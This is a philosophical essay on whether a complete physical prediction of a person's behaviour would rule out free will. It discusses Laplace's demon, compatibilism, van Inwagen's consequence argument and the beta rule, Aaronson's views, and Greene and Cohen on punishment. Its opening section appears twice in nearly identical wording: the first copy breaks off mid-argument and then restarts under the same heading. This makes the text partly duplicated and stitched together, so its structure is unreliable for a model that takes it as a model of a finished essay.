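# Free will and the complete prediction of human behaviour

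## The argument from prediction and the terms it uses

On most accounts, free will is the control over their actions that people need in order to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what that control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Outside philosophy, people usually express the worry in terms of prediction. If someone could calculate in advance everything a person was going to do, it is hard to see what would be left for that person to decide.

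Suppose Anna has until Friday to choose between a job at a hospital near her parents and a better-paid job abroad. On Monday a machine scans her brain and whatever in her surroundings could affect it, works out from the laws of physics what her body will do for the rest of the week, and prints the name of one employer on a card. The card goes into a drawer, and Anna hears nothing about it. She makes lists, rings her sister, changes her mind twice, and on Friday accepts the hospital's offer, which is what the card predicted. Suppose the machine is equally accurate about everything else she does. It then gives a complete prediction of her, meaning a correct forecast of every action, derived only from physical data and laws. Did she choose the hospital freely?

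Here is the argument that she did not.

1. The physical state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes every human action.
2. So enough data and enough computing power would predict every human action.
3. If someone could predict an action with certainty, the person who performed it could not have done otherwise.
4. Free will needs the ability to do otherwise.
5. So nobody has free will.

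The neuroscientist Sam Harris argues this way in his short book *Free Will*. Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that he imagines a scanner much like Anna's machine to expose the feeling of free will as an illusion. In a 2012 review of Harris in the philosophy magazine tpm, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias quotes his claim that detecting people's choices before they were aware of them "would directly challenge their status as conscious agents".

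### Laplace's intelligence

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the first two steps in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, published in 1814 and translated into English in 1902. He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. One formula would give it the movements of the greatest bodies and of the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon, though he did not use the word "demon".

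The passage assumes that the world has an exact state at each instant, that this state and the laws together determine everything else, and that people come under the same laws as planets. Laplace's confidence came from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated when Halley's comet would return in 1759, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows its path as certainly as a planet does, and that we only know less about the molecule. He made no exception for human choice. Even "the freest will", he wrote, cannot act without a motive that determines it, and anyone who believes otherwise has lost sight of the motive.

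Laplace begins from the principle that nothing happens without a cause and concludes directly that the present state of the universe fixes the next one. This does not follow, because a cause may only make its effect probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism is false. Determinism is a further claim about the laws of nature, and physics has not settled it. Quantum mechanics is the usual evidence against it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes interpretations on which quantum mechanics is deterministic.

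Laplace did not expect people to make such predictions. He wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, which is one reason his book is about probability.

"The state of the world" in step 1 also has to include much more than Anna's immediate surroundings. Suppose a bright star catches her eye on Thursday night, and she stays outside longer and thinks about her parents. On Monday that starlight was still three light-days away, far beyond the planets. If nothing travels faster than light, the facts on Monday that determine what she does on Thursday fill a sphere around her three light-days in radius, and a machine needs data on all of it to be certain about Thursday.

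Determinism is easy to confuse with fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A fatalist would say that Anna was going to end up at the hospital whatever she thought about it. Determinism does not imply this. If it is true, she ends up there because of what she thought and did, including the lists and the phone call, and her thoughts and actions follow from earlier states of the world.

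### Who denies which step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives two common views of what makes an action "up to" the person who performs it. One is that the person is able to do otherwise, meaning to perform a different action at the time. The other is that the person is the source of the action. Step 4 of the argument relies only on the first view, and some philosophers reject the argument for that reason.

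Compatibilism is the view that a person can have free will even if determinism is true. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true. A compatibilist may accept all of Laplace's claims and the possibility of Anna's machine, but must then reject either step 3 or step 4. Someone who rejects step 3 says that Anna could have done otherwise in the sense that matters, because if she had chosen the post abroad, nobody would have stopped her from taking it. Someone who rejects step 4 says that the control we care about is something other than the ability to do otherwise, for instance acting on her own reasons.

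Incompatibilism is the view that no one has free will if determinism is true. Incompatibilists read "could have done otherwise" more strictly, to mean that a different choice was possible even with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including Anna's history and state of mind. Under determinism, the same past and the same laws always give the same future, so no one could have done otherwise in this strict sense. A formal argument for this conclusion has dominated the debate since the 1970s.

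Libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political doctrine, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, so it implies that determinism is false. Libertarians therefore deny step 1. They can accept that the past fixes many human actions, perhaps most, but not all.

A free-will sceptic holds that people lack free will. The most straightforward sceptic accepts all five steps. Others do not need step 1, because they think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. Even a complete refutation of the argument from prediction would therefore not undermine their position.

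Nahmias's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* cites a survey of almost 1,000 philosophy faculty in which 59% called themselves compatibilists, 14% libertarians and 12% believers in no free will, with the rest undecided or holding some other view. The compatibilist majority would dispute step 3 or step 4 even if the physics in the first two steps were certain.

### What "would predict" means

Step 2 can be read in several ways, and its plausibility depends a good deal on the reading. A defender of the argument can accept that no one can predict a real person's behaviour as the machine predicts Anna's, because the step is not about what researchers can predict with the instruments and data they have.

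The claim is about what is possible in principle, but it matters whether the predictor is part of the universe. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish a predictor embedded in the universe, such as a scientist or a very powerful computer, from an observer outside it. An embedded predictor's forecast is a physical event that takes up time and memory and has effects, including on the person concerned if she learns of it. An external predictor's forecast is not part of the world it describes. Rummens and Cuypers leave open whether such an observer would be abstract, spiritual or material. They note that the philosopher Karl Popper made a similar distinction in 1950, between metaphysical determinism and scientific predictability.

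In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives "in principle" a usable meaning for predictors inside the world. He counts a person as predictable if some technology allowed by the laws of physics, however advanced, could learn enough about them to make the forecast without destroying them. The technology need not ever be built, just as a physicist can ask whether a signal could travel between two places without asking whether a phone line connects them.

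If determinism is true, little more is needed for an external predictor to be possible. If the state of the world on Monday and the laws together entail that Anna takes the hospital job, then a being who knows both, and can work out everything that follows from them, knows that she takes it. Determinism does not establish that an embedded predictor, one inside the world, is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on determinism says that, for such predictors, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all". It points to limits on computing power and to chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow until any forecast fails.

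This is a problem for step 2. If the predictor is outside the universe, step 2 follows from step 1 but adds almost nothing, since "a perfect reasoner who knew all the facts could work it out" is close to restating determinism. If the predictor is inside the universe, step 2 is a startling claim that step 1 does not establish. Anna's machine is inside the universe, in a room with a drawer. This makes the story vivid, but the usual reason for thinking such a forecast possible is determinism, which only supports prediction from outside.

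### Threat or evidence

Suppose nobody had ever built the machine, but Anna's week was otherwise the same, atom for atom. Most people will probably say that she would be no freer. If they are right, the threat to her freedom was that facts already in place on Monday had settled what she would do on Friday, and the forecast was only a sign of this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes this view. It compares a human life watched by Laplace's demon to a marionette unaware of its strings, and says that the strings alarm us whether or not any demon can predict us or would care to. The philosopher of science Peter Lipton (2005) gave a similar answer to a fifteen-year-old who had asked whether a theory of everything would destroy free will. He replied that predictability "in itself is not a special threat", because someone who knew you well enough to foresee every move would not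 be interfering with you merely by knowing.

Step 3, as it stands, contains a logical mistake. Necessarily, if the card is correct, then Anna takes the hospital job. It does not follow that, if the card is correct, Anna necessarily takes the hospital job. The necessity belongs to the link between the card and the choice, but step 3 applies it to the choice itself. Fatalists make the same mistake when they argue that if there are already truths about what I will do, then I must do it, and philosophers generally agree that this is a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism puts it this way: "Truth is not the same as necessity".

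A defender of the argument has a decent reply. The card was no lucky guess, and it was no mere truth about the future either. The machine derived it from facts that were fixed by Monday and from laws that Anna cannot change. That is a much better argument, but the past and the laws now do all the work, and the card could drop out. (An infallible predictor might be another matter. If God cannot be mistaken about what Anna will do, there is a real puzzle about how she could do anything else, and philosophers of religion still argue over it. A machine that is always right is not thereby a machine that cannot be wrong.)

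If the forecast is only evidence, we should ask how good it is and what it is evidence of. Nahmias gives the general form of scientific arguments against free will. The first premise is that some condition X would rule out free will, the second is that scientists are finding X to be true of us, and the conclusion is that we have no free will. Both premises must be true of the same X. If X is determinism, the first premise has serious defenders, but brain studies cannot establish the second, because determinism is a claim about closed systems and things outside the brain constantly affect it. If X is predictability, the second premise can be tested, but the first loses the support it had from the debate over determinism.

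The date of the data matters too. In the Stanford entry on determinism, a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he is a bit thirsty and he enjoyed doing the same on other Saturdays. Someone who predicted Ted's trip from these facts would be citing his reasons, and few people would feel that he had lost any freedom. Deriving the trip from the state of the world in 1900 is different, because nothing about that state was up to Ted. Anna's machine works from a scan made four days ahead, much of which records her own memories and attachments, so a compatibilist could well take its success as confirmation that the choice came from her.

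Some writers think prediction itself threatens free will. Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, takes scientific determinism to be a scenario in which free will could not exist, though she argues that scientific determinism contradicts itself. Aaronson makes a more detailed case by distinguishing two forms of compatibilism. Weak compatibilism says that Alice can have free will in a universe governed by mechanical laws. Strong compatibilism says that she can have it even if a machine actually exists that predicts all her choices, and she can read its forecasts and check them afterwards (as Anna could by opening the drawer on Saturday). Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one. If an outside entity could completely predict someone in practice as well as in principle, he finds it hard to see why we would still credit that person with free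 will.

One of his reasons is that determinism without prediction is too easy to assert to be frightening. A believer can say that God has an encyclopedia listing all future events, which only God can read. A secular thinker can do much the same by adding hidden facts to the present state of the world until it fixes the future. No observation could refute either claim, and Aaronson concludes that such determinism has no "fangs". This argument works against the bare assertion that everything is somehow settled. It works less well against step 1, which says that the laws of nature settle everything, because those laws have to fit what physicists observe. A thesis that nobody can test may also still be true.

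His other reason is stranger and, to my mind at least as a matter of argument, harder to set aside.

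## The argument from prediction and the terms it uses

Free will is the control over one's actions that a person needs, on most accounts, to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what that control is and whether anyone has it. Much of the disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Outside philosophy, people usually worry that if somebody could calculate in advance everything a person was going to do, that person would seem to have nothing left to decide.

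Anna has until Friday to choose between a job at a hospital near her parents and a better-paid post abroad. On Monday a machine scans her brain and whatever in her surroundings could affect it, uses the laws of physics to work out what her body will do for the rest of the week, and prints the name of one employer on a card. Anna hears nothing about the card. She makes lists, rings her sister, changes her mind twice, and on Friday accepts the hospital's offer, as the machine predicted. Suppose the machine gives a complete prediction of Anna, meaning that it correctly forecasts her every action using only physical data and laws. Did she choose the hospital freely?

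Here is the argument that she did not.

1. The physical state of the world, together with the laws of nature, fixes every human action.
2. So enough data and enough computing power would predict every human action.
3. If someone could predict an action with certainty, the person who performed it could not have done otherwise.
4. Free will needs the ability to do otherwise.
5. So nobody has free will.

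The neuroscientist Sam Harris argues this way in his book *Free Will*. Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports that he imagines a scanner much like Anna's machine to expose the feeling of free will as an illusion. A 2012 review of Harris in the philosophy magazine tpm quotes his claim that detecting people's choices before they were aware of them "would directly challenge their status as conscious agents".

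### Laplace's intelligence

The classic statement of the first two steps is in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knew, for a single instant, all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it, and that was vast enough to analyse these data. It could describe in one formula the movements of the greatest bodies and the lightest atom, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon.

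The passage assumes that the world has an exact state at each instant, that this state and the laws leave nothing open, and that people are subject to the same laws as planets. Laplace drew his confidence from astronomy. Alexis Clairaut had calculated when Halley's comet would return in 1759, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, and Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows its path just as certainly as a planet does, though we know less about the molecule. He made no exception for human choice, writing that even "the freest will" cannot act without a motive that determines it, and that anyone who believes otherwise has lost sight of the motive.

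He begins from the principle that nothing happens without a cause and concludes that the present state of the universe fixes the next one. This does not follow, because a cause may only make its effect probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), philosophers now generally accept that every event might have a cause even if determinism is false. Determinism is a further claim about what the laws are like, and physics has not settled it. Quantum mechanics is the usual evidence against it, but some interpretations of quantum mechanics, which Carl Hoefer describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, are deterministic.

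Laplace wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described, so he did not expect people to do the predicting. He held that we need probability, the subject of his book, partly because of our ignorance.

"The state of the world" in step 1 also covers more than the word "surroundings" suggests. Suppose a bright star catches Anna's eye on Thursday night, and she stays outside a little longer and thinks about her parents. On Monday that starlight was still three light-days away, far beyond the planets. If nothing travels faster than light, the facts on Monday that fix what she does on Thursday fill a sphere around her three light-days in radius, and a machine would need data on all of it to predict Thursday with certainty.

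Determinism does not imply fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A fatalist would say that Anna was going to end up at the hospital whatever she thought about it. If determinism is true, she ends up there because of what she thought and did, including her lists and phone call, and her thoughts and actions follow from earlier states of the world.

### Who denies which step

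The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) lists two common answers to what makes an action "up to" the person who performs it. One is that the person is able to do otherwise, meaning to perform a different action at the time. The other is that the person is the source of the action. Step 4 depends only on the ability to do otherwise, and some philosophers disagree with the argument for that reason.

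Compatibilism is the view that a person can have free will even if determinism is true. Compatibilists need not believe that determinism is true. A compatibilist may accept all of Laplace's claims and allow that Anna's machine is possible, but must then reject either step 3 or step 4. Someone who rejects step 3 says that Anna could have done otherwise in the sense that matters, because if she had chosen the post abroad, she would have taken it, since nobody was holding her back. Someone who rejects step 4 says that the control we care about is something else, such as acting on her own reasons.

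Incompatibilism is the view that no one has free will if determinism is true. Incompatibilists usually read "could have done otherwise" more strictly, to mean that a different choice was still possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed, including Anna's history and state of mind. If determinism is true, the same past and laws always give the same future, so on the strict reading nobody could have done otherwise. Philosophers formalised this argument in the 1960s and 1970s.

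Libertarians (the term is unrelated to the political doctrine) are incompatibilists who think that people have free will, and hence that determinism is false. They therefore deny step 1. They can accept that the past fixes many human actions, perhaps most, as long as it does not fix all of them.

Free-will sceptics hold that people lack free will. The most straightforward sceptics accept all five steps. Others reach the same conclusion without step 1, because they think free will is impossible for creatures like us whether or not determinism is true. Even a complete refutation of the argument from prediction would therefore not refute their view.

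In *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, Nahmias cites a survey of almost 1,000 philosophy faculty in which 59% called themselves compatibilists, 14% called themselves libertarians, 12% said there is no free will, and the rest were undecided or held some other view. The compatibilist majority would therefore reject step 3 or step 4 even if they accepted the physics in the first two steps.

### What "would predict" means

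Step 2 is more plausible on some readings than on others. It does not concern prediction in practice, meaning what researchers can predict with the instruments and data they have. A defender of the argument can therefore admit that no one can predict a real person's behaviour as the machine predicts Anna's.

The claim is about what is possible in principle, but it still matters whether the predictor is inside or outside the universe. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an embedded predictor, which is inside the universe, such as a scientist or a very powerful computer, from an external observer. An embedded predictor's forecast is itself a physical event that takes up time and memory and has effects, including effects on Anna if she learns of it. An external predictor's forecast is not part of the world it describes. Rummens and Cuypers leave open whether an external observer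 would be abstract, spiritual or material, and they note that the philosopher Karl Popper drew a similar distinction in 1950 between metaphysical determinism and scientific predictability.

For embedded predictors, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, gives "in principle" a usable meaning. He calls a person predictable if some technology allowed by the laws of physics, however advanced, could learn enough about them to make the forecast without destroying them. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone will ever build the device, just as a physicist can ask whether a signal could get from one place to another without asking whether there is a phone line.

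The possibility of an external predictor follows almost directly from determinism. If the state of the world on Monday and the laws of nature together entail that Anna takes the hospital job, then a being who knows both and can draw every consequence knows that she takes it. The possibility of an embedded predictor, one inside the world, does not follow in the same way. Hoefer writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that for such predictors, predictability and determinism "are simply not logically connected at all". His reasons are limits on computing power and chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions grow until they make any forecast unreliable.

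Step 2 follows from step 1 if the predictor is outside the universe, but then it adds little, because "a perfect reasoner who knew all the facts could work it out" nearly restates determinism. If the predictor is inside the universe, step 2 would be a surprising claim, and step 1 does not establish it. Anna's machine stands in a room with a drawer, so it is an embedded predictor, which is why the story is vivid. But the usual reason for thinking such a forecast possible is determinism, which supports only a forecast from outside the universe.

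### Threat or evidence

Suppose nobody had built the machine and Anna's week was otherwise the same. If she would be no freer, then the forecast itself did not threaten her freedom, but was a sign that facts already in place on Monday had settled what she would do on Friday.

Hoefer takes this line in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He compares a human life watched by the demon to a marionette that doesn't know it has strings. He thinks the strings are what alarm us, whether or not any demon can predict us or would care to. Lipton (2005), a philosopher of science, gave a similar answer on a public website to a fifteen-year-old who had asked whether a theory of everything would destroy free will. He replied that predictability "in itself is not a special threat", because someone who knew you well enough to foresee every move, and merely knew it, would not be interfering with you.

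The logical point behind this counts against step 3 as it stands. Necessarily, if the card is correct, then Anna takes the hospital job, but it does not follow that if the card is correct, she necessarily takes the job. The necessity applies to the link between the card and the choice, and arguing for step 3 on this ground mistakenly applies it to the choice itself. Fatalists make the same mistake when they argue that if there are already truths about what I will do, then I must do it. "Truth is not the same as necessity", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incompatibilism.

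A defender of the argument has a decent reply. The card was no lucky guess. The machine worked it out from facts about Monday and from laws of nature, and Anna can change neither. That is a much better argument, but the past and the laws now do all the work, and the card could drop out. (An infallible predictor might be another matter. If God cannot be mistaken about what Anna will do, there is a real puzzle about how she could do anything else. A machine that is always right is not thereby a machine that cannot be wrong.)

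If the forecast is only evidence, we should ask how good the evidence is and what it is evidence of. Nahmias sets out the general form of scientific arguments against free will. The first premise is that nobody can have free will if X is true, the second is that scientists are discovering that X is true, and the conclusion is that nobody has free will. The argument works only if both premises are true of the same X. If X is determinism, the first premise has serious defenders, but studies of brains cannot establish the second, because determinism is a claim about closed systems and a brain is constantly open to the world. If X is predictability, scientists can test the second premise, but someone has to explain why free will should require unpredictability.

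The worry about free will may not require strict determinism. Hoefer imagines a world in which particles appear without a cause, but only once in a thousand years across a vast region of space. Determinism is false in that world, but its people would have the same reasons as we do to wonder whether they are free.

The age of the data matters too. In another of Hoefer's examples, a man called Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on, he is a bit thirsty and he enjoyed doing the same on other Saturdays. Someone who predicted the trip from these facts would be citing Ted's reasons, and few people would feel that he had lost any freedom. Deriving the trip from the state of the world in 1900 is different, because nothing about that world was up to Ted. Anna's machine uses a scan only four days old, much of which records her own memories and attachments, so a compatibilist could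 well take its success as confirmation that the choice came from her.

Some writers do think that prediction itself threatens free will. Takács (2024), in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, treats scientific determinism as a scenario in which free will is impossible, and then tries to show that the scenario contradicts itself. Aaronson makes a more detailed case, distinguishing weak from strong compatibilism. Weak compatibilism holds that Alice can have free will in a universe that runs on mechanical laws. Strong compatibilism holds that she can have it even if a machine actually exists that predicts all her choices, and she can read and check its forecasts afterwards (as Anna could by opening the drawer on Saturday). He accepts the weak view but rejects the strong one, because he finds it hard to see why we would still credit someone with free will if an outside entity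 could completely predict them, in practice as well as in principle.

One of Aaronson's reasons is that determinism without prediction is so easy to assert that it isn't frightening. A believer can say that God has an encyclopedia of all future events, which only God can read. A secular thinker can similarly add hidden facts to the present state of the world until it fixes the future. No observation could refute either claim, and Aaronson concludes that such a determinism has no "fangs". His argument works against the bare assertion that everything is somehow settled, although a thesis that nobody can test may still be true. It works less well against step 1, which says that the laws of nature settle everything, because those laws have to fit what physicists observe.

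Aaronson's other reason is that a perfect predictor of Anna would respond to every situation exactly as she would, and he sees no operational difference between such a predictor and a second Anna. It is then unclear why we should call one of them the person and the other the model. This is a real problem for the idea of a perfect predictor, but it seems to be more about who Anna is than about whether she is in control. If the copy also chooses the hospital after weighing her parents against the salary, a compatibilist can say that the choice was free both times.

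Aaronson also counts accurate probabilities as prediction, such as those quantum mechanics gives for a radioactive atom. Suppose the best any machine could do was to give Anna a 70% chance of taking the hospital job, and such figures proved accurate over thousands of her choices. Determinism would then be false. Anna might well have been able to do otherwise even on the strict reading, as libertarians require, but Aaronson would be just as troubled as before.

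## Why sceptics say a fully predictable person is not free

Aaronson would worry about Anna's freedom even if the best possible machine could give only accurate odds on what she will do. The best-known argument against her freedom starts from a stronger assumption, determinism, and concludes that if it is true, nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Philosophers call it the consequence argument. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who gave it its standard form, thought of it in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers believed free will and determinism were compatible. He recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that he had great trouble publishing it because the journals' referees thought its conclusion was plainly false. It came out in 1975 as *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, and he gave three formal versions in his 1983 book *An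 Essay on Free Will*. Van Inwagen himself thinks that people have free will, and so that determinism is false. Sceptics who believe in determinism use the same argument to conclude that people do not have free will.

### From the remote past to Friday

Informally, the argument is that if determinism is true, our actions follow from the laws of nature and from events long before our birth. We have no say over either, so we have no say over what follows from them.

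To make this exact, van Inwagen introduced an operator, N. "N p" means "p, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p". For example, the Earth has a moon, and no one ever had any choice about that. He proposed two rules of inference, in which □p means that p is logically necessary and p → q means "if p, then q".

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer N p. Nobody has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4.
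- **Beta:** from N p and N(p → q), infer N q. Suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether all life on Earth ends if it does. Then nobody has a choice about whether all life on Earth ends.

For Anna's decision, let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L be all the laws of nature, and P be "Anna accepts the hospital's offer on Friday".

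1. □((H & L) → P). This is what determinism implies about Anna: the past and the laws together entail that she accepts.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This is line 1, rearranged by ordinary logic.
3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from line 2 by alpha.
4. N H. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by beta.
6. N L. This is a premise: nobody has ever had a choice about the laws of nature.
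7. N P. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by beta. Anna accepts the offer, and nobody, including Anna, ever had any choice about it.

The same seven lines work for any action by anyone.

The argument from prediction went wrong at step 3 by treating the choice itself as necessary because a link was necessary. Van Inwagen avoids this mistake. He never concludes that Anna's acceptance was logically necessary, and he allows that the past and the laws could have been different. He claims only that nobody has a choice about them, and he uses beta to infer that Anna had no choice on Friday either. His argument therefore depends heavily on beta.

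### The untossed coin

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample. Suppose Anna carries a fair coin all week and never tosses it. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. But Anna did have a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it.

But van Inwagen's two rules together imply that she had no such choice. *How to Make Beta Better* (Hausmann 2025) gives the derivation. Since p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, nobody has a choice about it, by alpha. If nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then two uses of beta show that nobody has a choice about p & q. The coin is a counterexample to this result, and since alpha looks undeniable, beta must be at fault. Van Inwagen conceded the point in 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia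 of Philosophy.

*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the counterexample works only on a certain reading of "no choice about", and only if we reject conditional excluded middle. Under this principle, either the coin would have landed heads if Anna had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have landed heads, then Anna could have made it land heads by tossing it. Many people doubt that there is any fact about how an untossed fair coin would have landed.

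Van Inwagen instead changed what N means. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, had they done it, the truth might have been false. Anna could have tossed the coin, and if she had, it might have landed heads. So "the coin does not land heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample no longer works.

Van Inwagen was less sure of the new beta than he had once been of the old one, but Hausmann proves it from a small part of the standard logic of "if it were, it would be" sentences. The rule is that if p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then q would still be true whatever anyone did. Alexander Pruss had already proved a simpler rule, which requires q to follow necessarily from p, in *Incompatibilism proved* (2013). Pruss's rule is enough for the consequence argument if we treat the past and the laws together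 as a single truth that no one can change.

Hausmann admits that the repair turns "able to make false" into a technical phrase with odd results. A barber who shaves himself counts as able to make it false that 2 + 2 = 5, because he does something he is able to do and "2 + 2 = 5" is in fact false. The logic still holds, but much of the argument's appeal came from premises that anyone would accept in ordinary words.

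### The cost of denying the premises

Once the logic is repaired, the dispute is about the premises. The premise about the past is now that nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, the remote past might have been different. A compatibilist can deny this premise, or the matching one about the laws, without thinking that Anna can change the past, and David Lewis does so in his reply to the argument.

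Van Inwagen defends the premise about the past in *Ginet's Principle* (2025), which takes its title from the philosopher Carl Ginet's remark that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". He also argues that believing in both determinism and free will has an odd consequence. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws of nature already settle that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07. The next day Sophie, who believes in both, tells Tim that he should have stopped at two and that he was able to. She is then committed to saying that at five o'clock Tim was able to do something he would do only if a causally impossible event happened first, an ability van Inwagen calls the power to work miracles.

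In van Inwagen's next example, you will have to answer "Yes" or "No" to an important question next week, and you believe that you will say "Yes", perhaps because you think a time traveller told you. A friend whose life depends on your answer begs you to promise to say "No". You refuse because you think you would be unable to keep the promise. But if you are both a compatibilist and a determinist, your friend can point out that, on your own view, being determined to say "Yes" does not make you unable to say "No". Van Inwagen is not sure how you should explain your refusal.

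There does seem to be an answer. To promise honestly, I have to believe that I will do what I promise, so I can refuse to promise because I expect to say "Yes", whether or not I am able to say "No". The example still shows how quickly we go from "I know that I won't" to "I can't", and the argument from prediction depends on that step.

Van Inwagen offers what he calls a way of "counting costs" and does not claim to have refuted anyone. He even gives the compatibilist a comparison. Suppose the past and the laws settle that a certain window pane will never break. If someone threw a brick at it, it would still break, and then the past and the laws would not have settled that it never would. Similarly, if Tim had used his ability to stop at two, nothing would have settled that he would have three. The compatibilist can say this and accept that it sounds odd.

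### What a perfect forecast adds

The consequence argument shows at most what follows if determinism is true. It gives no reason to think determinism is true, but a machine like Anna's might.

Successful prediction would be evidence, but not proof, that physical facts determine what people do. If the machine made 10,000 independent forecasts and every one was correct, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about three in 10,000. Undetermined choices might still occur occasionally, or might occur often but happen to have the most likely outcome.

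Rare exceptions matter here because some defenders of free will think that free choices are themselves rare. Van Inwagen argues in *Thinking about Free Will* that if the reasons for one option seem to you clearly and decisively stronger, you are not able to take the other. He also argues that answering the phone without considering whether to is not a free act. On his view, only choices in which we deliberate and find no obvious answer could be free, and those are at best a small proportion. He thinks we can still be responsible for much more, since a drunk driver may be unable to avoid the pedestrian in front of him but was able to avoid driving drunk. If free choices are this rare, a machine could correctly predict nearly everything a person did without providing any evidence about the choices that matter. The useful test would be a long run of hard choices like Anna's, where she could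 see good reasons on both sides and changed her mind twice. If the machine predicted those correctly as well, it would be hard to identify any undetermined choices.

Sceptics also say that Anna's choice of job feels open on Monday, and hers to settle, because nobody, including Anna, knows its causes. The machine would not make her choice any more fixed than it already was, but it would show that someone who knew the causes could tell on Monday which job she would take.

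There is a gap, though, between the machine's data and line 4 of the argument. H describes the world before there were people, whereas the machine scanned Anna on Monday. Much of what it found, such as her attachment to her parents, may be partly the result of her own earlier choices. If so, the premise that nobody ever had a choice about H does not carry over to Monday's data. A forecast from the state of the world before her birth would give the sceptic what the argument needs, but Monday's scan helps only if we have reason to think that earlier data would have worked equally well.

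If the machine is never wrong about anyone, does it follow that nobody could have done otherwise? That depends on what "could have" means, as van Inwagen shows with two examples in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025). A politician tells a careless colleague, "You could have ended my career", meaning that it very nearly happened. He says the same words to an enemy who knew about his secret bank account and kept quiet, meaning that the enemy had the power to do it.

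If "could have done otherwise" means that there was a real chance of it, the machine's perfect record is good evidence that nobody could have. The record is much weaker evidence if the phrase means that the person was able to, because it shows only that people always did what the machine forecast, and everyone agrees that we have abilities we never use.

A sceptic might challenge Anna to prove that she can do something other than what the machine has forecast by doing it. Richard Taylor, who supervised van Inwagen's doctoral thesis, used to issue a similar challenge about causally determined events. Van Inwagen rejects the challenge, although he agrees with Taylor's conclusion. Nobody can obey the command "Do something that you are not actually going to do". If failing to obey it showed a lack of ability, nobody would ever be able to do anything except what they in fact do, even if determinism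 were false and nobody made forecasts.

The machine's record supports determinism, but determinism implies that a person could not have acted otherwise only when combined with the premises about the past and the laws of nature. A compatibilist who denies one of those premises can accept the whole record without accepting that conclusion.

### The transparent bottleneck

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen think people may not need to read the consequence argument to change their minds about free will. In *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004), they predicted that brain science would change people's minds by giving them "a new appreciation of old arguments", without any decisive new discovery.

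Genes, upbringing, illness and social circumstances can affect what a person does only by affecting the brain, so the brain is a bottleneck for all of these causes. Until now people have not been able to see inside it, so they have been able to imagine that something there makes free choices. Greene and Cohen expected neuroscience to turn it into a "transparent bottleneck", with detailed images of the structures that produce an action and equations for how they work. They thought people could dismiss a general argument against free will but not a picture of the mechanism at work.

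Greene and Cohen's main concern was punishment. Retributivists hold that we should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it. Consequentialists hold that punishment is justified only by its good effects, such as deterring crime. Greene and Cohen think that retribution, unlike deterrence, requires free will. They imagine future jurors trying a man who has killed his wife in a jealous rage, and predict that the jurors will no longer care whether he could have done otherwise. They expect courts to keep punishing people for practical reasons, but to see no point in picking out those who are "truly deeply guilty".

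The legal scholar Stephen Morse replies that legal responsibility has always depended on whether the defendant was rational and acted intentionally, not on whether the act had causes. He argues that a scan showing what caused a rational, intentional act does not make it any less rational or intentional. He calls the idea that causes excuse people the "fundamental psycholegal error". Greene and Cohen accept that the law as written is compatibilist, but they say people support it because they believe criminals really could have done otherwise.

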